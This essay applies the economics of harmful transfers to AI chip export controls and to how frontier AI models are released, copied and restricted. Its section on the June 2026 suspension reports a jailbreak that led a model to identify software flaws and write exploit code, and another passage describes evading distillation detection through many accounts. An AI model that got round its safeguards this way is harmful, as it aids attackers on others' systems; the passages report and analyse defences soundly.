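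Blocking a sale is a public good for everyone who fears it. Suppose three rivals would each lose 60 from a sale, and the seller wants 100 to call it off. Any two could pay 50 each and be better off. All three together would pay only 33.3 each, but then any one could leave and let the other two pay. If they decide independently, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each joins with probability 37.5%. At least two then join only about 32% of the time, so the sale usually goes ahead, although blocking it would cost the rivals 100 and save them 180. In another equilibrium all three stay out, since joining alone achieves nothing.

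Free riding is less of a problem when the group needs every member. In the patent example, firms 1 and 2 could block the larger improvement only by acting together, but either could block the smaller one alone, so each is tempted to leave that to the other. A harm small enough for one party to buy off may therefore be harder to prevent than a larger one.

A defender of Coase could object that the problem is unclear property rights, because nobody can exclude the free riders. Ellingsen and Paltseva therefore consider an asset whose owners can deny access. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they bargain together, they buy the good cable and each gains 8. But suppose family A refuses to take part, waits until family B has installed a cable, and then pays half of what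 access is worth to it. Counting that payment, family B would gain 4 from the good cable and 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one. Family A then gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating.

This example requires that family A can commit to ignoring every offer and making none until the cable is in place. Ellingsen and Paltseva concede that the inability to make an offer is debatable. People also seem to cooperate more than the theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, an experiment based on Dixit and Olson's game, found that outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted.

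Buyers may also form a ring, a group that agrees not to bid against each other. This is usually bad for the seller. If two buyers each value an asset at 10 and would each lose 6 if the other got it, bidding against each other leaves both at about −6. A ring could let one of them buy it for almost nothing and compensate the other, leaving them with a total of 4 instead of −12. If the loss were 12 instead of 6, the ring should buy nothing.

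Members of such a ring therefore have to decide whether anyone should buy and, if so, who, often without knowing each other's valuations. In standard auctions, a ring can eliminate competition even then. *Collusion in Auctions with Externalities* (Caillaud and Jehiel, 1998) finds that collusion can be imperfect when the members would harm each other. For intermediate levels of harm, the seller does best with an auction in which the buyers still collude but reach an outcome that is inefficient for them as a group. A seller therefore can't assume that a ring will act as a single well-informed buyer.

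### Agreements that are easier to keep

A binding contract among all the parties, including the seller, removes the temptation for a smaller group to make a separate deal. *Multilateral contracting with externalities* (Gomes) analyses contracts that the parties write and renegotiate over time. There are no delays if it is efficient for all of them to contract together, but delays arise if it isn't and contracts benefit outsiders. Some inefficiency can then remain even when bargaining is almost frictionless.

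Consent rights can make resale efficient, and they would also stop the cycle over the patent. Firm 3 would need the agreement of firms 1 and 2 to buy. It could afford to compensate them if the process cut its cost to zero, but not if the process cut its cost only to 25.

Parties can also sign contracts that take effect only if the others sign. The three rivals could each promise to pay 33.3 on condition that all three do. A rival that refused would cancel the agreement and lose 60 when the sale went ahead, so each has a reason to sign. Segal shows that a seller who can use conditional contracts achieves the efficient outcome for the parties while threatening each refuser with the worst possible punishment. The seller collected 18 from A, B and C in the same way, so whether a conditional contract helps the losers depends on who writes it.

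Such contracts work best in small groups. If each party has a 1% chance of failing to sign by accident, a contract that needs every signature succeeds 97% of the time with three parties but only 37% with a hundred. Segal proves that even under more flexible conditions, when there are very many parties, such small accidents make each party's decision nearly irrelevant and the inefficiency returns.

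One of the three rivals may refuse to sign because it expects the other two to pay 50 each once the contract lapses, which would still leave them better off. The rivals can prevent this by setting the signing date so close to the sale that there is no time for a second agreement. A government with authority over all three could instead make them contribute, and Dixit and Olson propose a form of coercion to restore efficiency. But countries that fear the sale of a weapon have no such authority above them.

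## Judging transfers of AI chips and computing power

A government has to negotiate to stop another country's weapons sale, but it can forbid its own companies to sell. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2026 it allowed some sales again in return for a quarter of their value, although many of its own legislators consider such sales dangerous.

### From permission to a halt

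The sales involved the H200, a processor that the American company Nvidia makes for training and running AI models. It is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow into China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, changed its rules in January. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they should be denied.

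The government collects its 25% share as an import duty, perhaps because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips have to enter the United States before they go to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that an independent laboratory must test them there, and that officials still presume against approving shipments from anywhere else. Trump's proclamation, in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25% duty on such imports but exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and other domestic uses. It also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

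Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the duty applied to the full sale price, the government's share was $600 million. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that these shipments had stopped. She did not say why, or whether they would resume.

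Beijing restricted H200 imports to make China less dependent on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips, while about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. Most of these were probably not included in the $2.4 billion, because that would be only $4,000 a chip. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Under those rules, the chips stored there had already reached China.

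### Filling in the harm table

Nobody involved has published a harm table for these sales, so assigning the model's roles requires interpretation. Nvidia is the seller, but it needs a permit that only the American government can grant and charges for. The possible holders are the approved Chinese companies, American cloud companies and AI developers, data centres in other countries, and anyone who gets or rents the chips from them.

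A sale to a Chinese company could harm the American government, American AI developers that compete with Chinese ones, and American customers that have to wait longer for chips. It could also harm Huawei, China's leading chip designer, by taking away its customers. China's government gains computing power for its industry but loses some of the pressure on that industry to build its own chips. Its import restrictions suggest that this loss mattered more to it once purchases became large.

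The status quo is harder to define for AI chips than for a missile. If Nvidia sells nothing under licence, Chinese companies still have Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. A licensed sale does harm only through the difference it makes to what they would have had anyway.

| Entry | Evidence about its size |
|---|---|
| Value of the chips to Chinese buyers | They paid $2.4 billion in one quarter, so at least that much |
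| Harm to American security | No figure |
| Harm to American AI developers | No figure |
| Harm to American customers who have to wait | No figure; the licence conditions aim to keep it at zero |
| Harm to Huawei | No figure |
| Effect on China's government | No figure; its restrictions suggest a net harm from large imports |

Measuring the harm to American developers would require estimating how much sooner Nvidia's chips allow Chinese labs to release new models, and what American companies lose as a result. If the chips brought each release forward by six months, an American company would lose a lot or very little, depending on how easily its customers could switch to a Chinese model.

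Legislators treat the security harm as too important to weigh against money. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces a hearing on 3 December at which the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that national security is the one preeminent function of government. Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. Both are probably right, but the ten approved buyers are commercial companies, and the harm depends on how much of their computing power would reach the military or help it indirectly. If the harm were unlimited, no chip sale would be acceptable, but the bills that Congress is considering would not ban all sales.

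### Why a quarter of the price is the wrong charge

An efficient charge would make each buyer pay for the harm that its purchase does to others. A levy set as a percentage of the price does this only if the harm equals that percentage of the price. In an invented example, Nvidia can make a chip for $10,000 and sells it for $30,000. A 25% levy adds $7,500, so the buyer pays $37,500.

| Buyer | Value to the buyer | Harm to others | Joint value after the cost of the chip | Buys with the levy? | Buys if it pays for the harm? |
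|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 45 | 1 | 34 | Yes | Yes |
| Small start-up | 35 | 1 | 24 | No | Yes |
| AI lab that works for the military | 60 | 70 | −20 | Yes | No |

Under the levy, the harmless start-up doesn't buy but the dangerous lab still does. The levy would be exactly right only for a buyer that did harm of 7.5. The right rate would be about 3% for the shop and 233% for the lab. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its price to 20, the levy would drop to 5, although each chip would do as much harm as before.

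A government could set a different rate for each buyer, but it would need to know which buyer is the lab and which is the shop, and the lab has a strong incentive to pose as a shop. This is the earlier problem of a buyer that privately knows how much harm it would cause.

Supporters of the arrangement could reply that the levy doesn't need to measure harm, because officials can refuse a licence to the lab. That is reasonable if the officials can identify the lab. But then the levy mostly discourages buyers who have already passed the screening, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more buyers. In any case, Trump's proclamation justifies the duty by America's dependence on imported semiconductors, not as a charge for harm.

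### Smuggled chips and rented computing

A licence decides only who gets the chip first. As in the theory of resale, controlling the first sale achieves little if later transfers are unrestricted. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Nobody has established how many, which McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the most important question that the hearings left unanswered. Without that number, nobody can say how much a licensed sale adds to what China would have had anyway.

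According to The Straits Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, The Information alleged in December 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, had used thousands of smuggled chips to build a new model, and that the smugglers had taken the hardware apart abroad before moving it into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched".

The hearings centred on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire, drawing partly on reporting by The New York Times, writes that it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, no customers and no experience of running data centres. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers could ship it the chips without a licence because on paper it was Singaporean. In the model's terms, a bid far too large for the bidder's own business suggests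 that the bid reflects somebody else's valuation. This is a warning sign, not proof, since cloud companies often borrow against a big customer's contract.

Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang concedes that no company can stop smuggling alone. Investigators have not yet determined what Nvidia knew.

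Customers who rent chips remotely don't need to smuggle them. The investor Stephen Wu explains in The Straits Times that a chip can sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. When a data centre rents out its chips, its row in the harm table should describe its tenants rather than its owner. Those tenants, unlike the owner, can change from one day to the next.

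A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. BIS issued it, though a press release from BIS (2026) attributes the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster sets out the main provisions:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries.
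- "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000, counting linked data centres together.
- Data centres that were already providing this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

American export rules measure a chip's computing speed by its total processing performance. The January policy covers chips rated below 21,000, so about 570 chips at that limit would reach the threshold. Several Chinese companies each bought far more than that, at 10,000 H200s. The rule should therefore cover any data centre where a Chinese company rents enough computing power to train a leading model, while still allowing ordinary business use.

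It will be much harder to discover who the tenant is. The data centre control depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer with hidden owners will not volunteer who they are. Someone could also split a large order among data centres that appear unconnected. And McGuire points out that the rules don't prohibit sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identifies two such customers. These gaps matter more now that the rule has closed an easier route.

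### Putting American buyers first

Selling to China could also harm American companies by leaving fewer chips for them. The January policy requires exporters to certify that an export won't delay any American order or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. For all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong to go to China or Macau under this policy, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million.

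The cap is easy to check against shipping records. The promise about factory capacity is much harder to check, because it concerns chips that TSMC might have made for someone else. BIS plans to confirm the certifications routinely, but the exporter knows best whether the promise holds, and it earns money from the sale.

Some legislators wanted a stronger guarantee. The GAIN AI Act, which Republican senator Jim Banks sponsored in 2025, would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Faisal (2026), retelling a Bloomberg report in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Nvidia lobbied against the bill with White House support and that the measure was dropped from that year's defence bill. Huang now says America should have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country.

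Priority for domestic buyers solves the problem of waiting but does little for security. Once American orders are full, the remaining chips can still go to China and do just as much harm. An American developer could use its priority to buy chips it didn't need, just to keep them from a Chinese competitor. But other American developers could free ride on its purchase, so this would probably be rare. It would also be wasteful, because a ban could keep the chips out of China without anyone buying them.

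### Does refusing to sell build up Huawei?

Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and has warned that export controls encourage Chinese companies to develop competing chips. The Commerce Department makes a similar case in a press release from BIS (2026), in which under secretary Jeffrey Kessler predicts that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

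This argument is strongest over a period of several years. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write software for them, and their spending helps fund Nvidia's next chip rather than Huawei's. If they have to use Huawei's chips, Huawei gets the revenue and the experience. It could eventually become a full second supplier, in China and elsewhere, and Washington would then lose its power to set conditions, as nuclear suppliers did when buyers could play them off against each other. Licensed buyers also have to screen their customers and report remote users, while smugglers and Huawei's customers give Washington no such information. Huawei shows signs of progress. It said in September that its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips.

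The case for refusing is that Chinese companies need more computing power now, and Huawei's chips are still a worse way to get it than Nvidia's. Poe Zhao, an analyst, says in The Straits Times that training on Chinese chips usually takes more time and engineering. Wu adds that Chinese companies may have to use more domestic chips to make up for their weaker performance, which uses more electricity and costs more money. He thinks they can afford this because electricity in China is cheap and the state subsidises the chips. Nvidia's chips would still save them time and engineering work, which matters in a race.

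The effect of selling Nvidia chips to China depends largely on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to them. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's sales take no business from Huawei and add fully to China's computing power. If Huawei has chips it can't sell, Nvidia's chips partly replace them and do less harm. Since AsiaOne reports growing demand for computing power in China, Huawei can probably sell most of what it makes. Refusing to sell Nvidia chips would then do little for Huawei's sales this year, but it could still help Huawei over time by persuading investors that there will be customers when its factories are ready.

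As an invented example, suppose that refusing keeps 100 units of computing power a year out of China, but also leads Huawei to produce an extra 20 units in the first year, 40 in the second, 60 in the third, and so on. For the first four years, China gains less computing power each year than it would have without the refusal. Huawei's extra production makes up the annual difference in the fifth year and the cumulative difference in the ninth. If the extra production grew half as fast, it would not make up the annual difference until the tenth year. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive should therefore be more willing to refuse than someone who expects a long competition.

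Selling also keeps China dependent only if Chinese buyers expect to be able to keep buying. Washington banned sales of these chips, then allowed them, and may soon give Congress the power to stop them again, so it cannot easily commit to remaining a reliable supplier. Beijing has good reason to develop Huawei whatever Washington does this year, and its restrictions on the H200 already reserve customers for Huawei. A refusal to sell therefore gives Huawei only a little more protection than it already has, which weakens the argument for selling. On present evidence, refusing seems the better policy for chips well ahead of Huawei's. For chips that Huawei can match in quality and quantity, a ban would achieve little and might do harm.

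### The measures before Congress

By early December, leaders in both houses had agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. McGuire expects all three to become law by the end of 2026.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Banks got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July. According to Faisal, the Act also targets remote access and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, so H200 sales would remain possible. A law is a firmer commitment than a policy that an agency can change overnight. But 18 months is short compared with the time Huawei needs to build up production, and buyers and sellers may wait for the ban to end.

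The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad. This would make smuggling easier to detect and might show how common it is. But tracking a chip's location cannot reveal who rents it. Nvidia has announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States will have to use its tracking software, which could help government auditors.

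The MATCH Act would deal with the second supplier directly by restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. If it works, refusing to sell chips becomes safer, because Huawei will find it harder to replace them. But the United States would need the cooperation of countries whose companies lose business, which is the usual difficulty with a cartel. ASML, for example, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Negotiators have already softened the bill to let companies service restricted machines with American permission.

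### Many chips and repeated sales

In the model, the seller has one indivisible asset and sells it once, while Nvidia sells chips by the thousand every quarter. The harm from selling one more chip depends on how many the buyer already has. Suppose a lab needs 10,000 chips to train an AI model that could compete with the best. Another 1,000 chips would let it do so if it already has 9,000, but would make little difference if it has 2,000. A harm table for chips would therefore need a row for each quantity as well as each buyer. Limits on quantity, such as the 50% cap and the threshold for rented computing, fit this problem better than a percentage of the price, although nobody has shown that either limit is at the right level.

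Repeated sales also let the seller adapt. Liu reports in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* that Nvidia was preparing a chip specially for Chinese customers, several of whom had already ordered it. A weaker chip does less harm, but if the rules limit each chip and not the total, a buyer can make up some of the difference by ordering more.

The largest departure from the model is that a government can forbid a sale. In the theory, those who fear a sale have to pay the seller not to make it. Here the government has the right to decide, so Nvidia pays to sell and bears the loss if the government refuses. This removes the incentive to develop something dangerous just to be paid for withholding it. It also makes refusal cheap for the government. At the rate of the last licensed quarter, the government would give up about $600 million in duty every three months, while Nvidia would lose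 the profit on $2.4 billion of sales. If the government had to compensate Nvidia, it would have to judge the size of the harm more carefully.

The model also leaves out the Chinese government's power to forbid its companies to buy. An American licence is therefore no longer enough for Chinese companies to get the chips, and an American official estimating the harm from a sale has to predict what the Chinese government will let them import.

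## Judging transfers of frontier AI models and dangerous capabilities

A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, but the owner of a trained AI model can copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, at almost no cost and still have the original. A developer therefore chooses a set of recipients instead of a single buyer. It can also let people use the model without giving anyone a copy.

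### Four ways to hand over a model

A developer can offer access to a model through an interface, where customers send requests over the internet and the developer runs the model on its own computers. It can also send someone a copy of the weights, sell the whole company, or publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Transfer | Whom the developer can exclude | Can it withdraw the model later? | Can it stop resale? |
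|---|---|---|---|
| Access through an interface | Anyone it can identify | Yes, within hours | Partly, since customers can pass on the model's answers |
| A copy of the weights | Anyone it doesn't send a copy to | No, unless the recipient cooperates | Only by contract |
| Purchase of the company | Every bidder but one | Hardly ever | No, because the new owner decides |
| Open release | Nobody | No | No, but anyone can get the model free |

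None of the companies or officials in the cases below used the economists' model to explain their decisions, so applying it here is an interpretation.

### A customer that might change hands

Buying a company also gives the buyer that company's access to other firms' models. Windsurf made a coding tool that relied partly on Claude, the American company Anthropic's family of models. In June 2025, days after news leaked that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's access to its Claude 3.x models. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf had less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the reported purchase was the main reason, and said "it would be odd for us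 to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

Anthropic had supplied Windsurf even though it already competed with Anthropic's own coding tool. Only Windsurf's likely owner had changed, not the product or the price, which makes this a fairly clear case of an identity-dependent externality. Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which may well have contributed but doesn't explain the timing.

The cut-off was incomplete because Windsurf's users could still connect their own Claude accounts, and Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other providers. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep data generated by Claude away from OpenAI. If so, these remaining ways to use Claude through Windsurf weakened that protection.

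OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology, and another company, Cognition, bought the rest. Anthropic had acted on a wrong forecast of who would own Windsurf. A developer that provides its model through an interface can correct such a mistake by restoring access. If Anthropic had sold Windsurf a copy of the weights, it would have had to predict every future owner before the sale.

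### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time,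 so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

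If those tests are right, this jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, so it did almost no harm. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government gave no reasoning in its letter that could be compared with Anthropic's. A minor jailbreak can also be a sign that worse ones exist. Anthropic thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

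Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. The public got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

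The order could work within hours only because Anthropic ran the model itself. If Anthropic had published the weights, no government could have recalled them. The case also shows that a seller can exclude a group only if the seller can identify its members. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Even with perfect checks, nationality would be a crude measure of harm, because an American criminal would have kept access to Fable 5 while a foreign hospital trying to protect its network would have lost it.

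The order may also have discouraged developers from sharing what they know. An anonymous legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asks why a developer would cooperate with government testing if it thought inaccurate results could lead to such drastic action. This is a serious problem because the developer often knows most about what its model can do. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

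### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic at first limited a model of this class to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It kept the two-version arrangement in September, when Fable 5.1 became generally available and Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

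The main argument for such staged releases is that the same skill serves attackers and defenders. Anyone who finds a software flaw can exploit it or fix it. Giving the model to a defender therefore benefits everyone who uses the software, so those users' entries in the defender's row of the harm table are negative.

Suppose a widely used program has 100 undiscovered flaws, and users lose 1 for each flaw that an attacker finds before a defender does. If attackers and defenders receive the model together and each side finds half the flaws first, users lose 50. If defenders have the model to themselves long enough to fix 80 flaws, attackers find only half of the remaining 20 first, and users lose 10. This benefit depends on users installing the fixes and on no partner leaking the model. Organisations that aren't partners have to wait, and a more capable model may find flaws that the last one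 missed, so each new model may need its own head start.

An interface also gives the developer information that a seller of weapons lacks. A dangerous buyer can hide its intentions when it bids, but a developer that runs the model can see what customers ask it to do. Anthropic uses classifiers to scan for signs of cyberattacks and keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 redirects some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model.

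This screening applies to individual requests, so it is much more precise than a rule based on nationality. It still burdens honest customers. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because a wider safety margin makes it harder for a dangerous request to get through.

### When the seller can make copies

Economists have studied a similar problem with data, which a seller can also copy freely. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities*, consider one seller and several competing firms that use data to make predictions. Let x_i be the improvement in firm i's predictions, from 0 if it gets no data to 1 if it gets everything. Before payments, firm i's payoff is

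v_i x_i − the sum of h_ji x_j over every other firm j

This resembles the model of a single asset, except that the seller can set x at 1 for every firm. To find the efficient allocation, add up all the firms' payoffs and collect the terms that contain x_i. Giving firm i all the data changes the total by

v_i − the sum of the harms h_ij to the other firms

whatever the others receive. The seller can therefore decide about each firm separately. It should give firm i all the data if this amount is positive and none if it is negative. Giving it part of the data never helps, because gains and harms both grow in proportion to x_i.

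Copying also makes threats more powerful. If a party refuses to take part, the seller of a single asset can threaten to supply only one of that party's rivals, but a seller of data can threaten to supply them all. Agarwal and colleagues find that the harm firms suffer when rivals get the data increases the maximum a seller can earn, even if fewer firms end up with it, and that some firms pay although they receive nothing.

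The earlier revenue formula extends to this case if the seller knows all the valuations and harms, none of which is negative, and can carry out its threats. For each firm i, the seller collects either v_i, which the firm would pay for its copy, or the sum of the harms h_ij, which the others would pay to deny it one, whichever is larger.

In an invented example, a copy of an AI model's weights is worth 10 to firm 1 and 8 to firm 2. Firm 2 loses 4 if firm 1 gets a copy, and firm 1 loses 12 if firm 2 gets one. The seller threatens each firm that it will give a copy to the other.

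| Who gets a copy | Firm 1's payoff before paying | Firm 2's payoff before paying | Joint value | Firm 1 pays | Firm 2 pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Firm 1 only | 10 | −4 | 6 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Firm 2 only | −12 | 8 | −4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Both | −2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 18 |

An exclusive sale to firm 1 is best for the two firms as a group and for the seller. Firm 1 pays 10 for the model and 12 to keep it from firm 2. If a copy were worth more than 12 to firm 2, the seller would do better to supply both firms.

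Exclusivity is hard to maintain, however, because after firm 1 has paid 22, the seller can make another copy for almost nothing and sell it to firm 2 for up to 8. A seller that has handed over its only missile has no second one to sell. If firm 1 expects the second sale, it will pay only 10, so the seller earns 18 in total and the joint value falls from 6 to 2. To deter the second sale, firm 1 could insist on a refund of more than 8 if firm 2 ever gets a copy from the seller. Firm 1 would need a way to detect the copy, which is easier if firm 2 sells a public product than if it uses the model in secret.

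The earlier results about private information also hold for copies. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves sale is still efficient if firms privately know only what they would gain and suffer. In the example, firm 1 would pay 12 and firm 2 would pay nothing. The seller still can't learn from firms how much harm they would cause.

Maximising revenue is much harder when firms privately know the harms they would suffer. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the problem is at least as difficult as finding the best way to sell several products to one customer, which can require an infinite menu of lotteries. They solve two simpler versions. In one, the decision about each firm depends only on its own valuation and the harms it would do to others, and the seller generally supplies fewer firms than would be efficient.

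Assuming that harms add up can give the wrong answer for a model with hacking skills. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) studies a case in which the harm between two buyers depends on what both have. Suppose firm 2's copy costs firm 1 a loss of 12 if firm 1 has no copy, but only 3 if firm 1 can use its own copy to find and fix its weaknesses. Supplying both firms then gives firm 1 a payoff of 7 and firm 2 a payoff of 4, for a joint value of 11, so sharing is now better than an exclusive sale.

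### Copying a model through its answers

A firm that can't buy the weights may be able to copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs. The developer can stop further copying by cutting off the firm's access, but the new model keeps the abilities it has already learned.

The variable x_i can represent a partial copy. Suppose firm 1 buys the model exclusively and offers a public service based on it, and firm 2 distils that service into a model that gives it 60% of the benefit. Firm 1 then loses 60% of 12, or 7.2, despite its exclusive contract, so it would pay at most 14.8 for the contract instead of 22.

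Hawley lists distillation among the kinds of request that Fable 5 sometimes redirects to the older model. When this happens, a copier can learn only from the weaker model's answers. Distillation is probably harder to detect than an attack, because each question can be ordinary. The number and pattern of the questions may reveal the copier, but the copier can hide them by using many accounts. A developer estimating the harm from a new customer should therefore also consider who might train a model on the answers.

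### Open release and removing dangerous material

Open release gives the model to everyone, including those who would do more harm than good with it. In the table above, it means giving both firms a copy, with a joint value of 2. But the table leaves out recipients who would benefit without harming anyone. Suppose 20 small firms would each gain 1 from a free copy and would be unaffected by anyone else's copy. Supplying only them and firm 1 would be best, with a joint value of 26. If the developer couldn't tell the small firms from firm 2, it would have to choose between supplying firm 1 alone, with a joint value of 6, and releasing the model to everyone, with a joint value of 22.

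Open release can therefore be the right choice when exclusion is difficult and the worst recipient does limited harm. If firm 2 could use the model to do harm of 40 instead of 12, the joint value of open release would be −6. Open release would then be the wrong choice, and the 20 small firms would have to go without the model.

A developer can also try to reduce the harm itself, for instance by leaving material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data. Suppose this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and the developer's previous model scored 30%.

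The removal cancels about a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model, so the new version is still far better at hacking. We can't tell from the scores alone how much harm the removal prevents. It may matter a lot if attackers need a model that scores 85% to break into a well-defended company, but it makes little difference if they need only 70%.

Removing a skill from a model has an important advantage for open release, because it doesn't rely on the developer monitoring users. Someone with the weights can switch off a separate classifier, but to restore a missing skill they have to find suitable material and train the model further. Removal also takes the skill away from defenders. Anthropic can offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers, while a developer that publishes a single set of weights has to choose one level of ability for everyone.

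Most of the theory treats the harm table as fixed, but the seller of an AI model can change it, for example by making the model safer. Its incentive to do so depends on how it earns money. A developer that sells a public service has good reason to make its model safer, since governments and customers may otherwise reject it. A seller that charges others to withhold a model would earn less if the model became safer, which is another reason to be wary of such payments.

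### China's distinction between access and transfer

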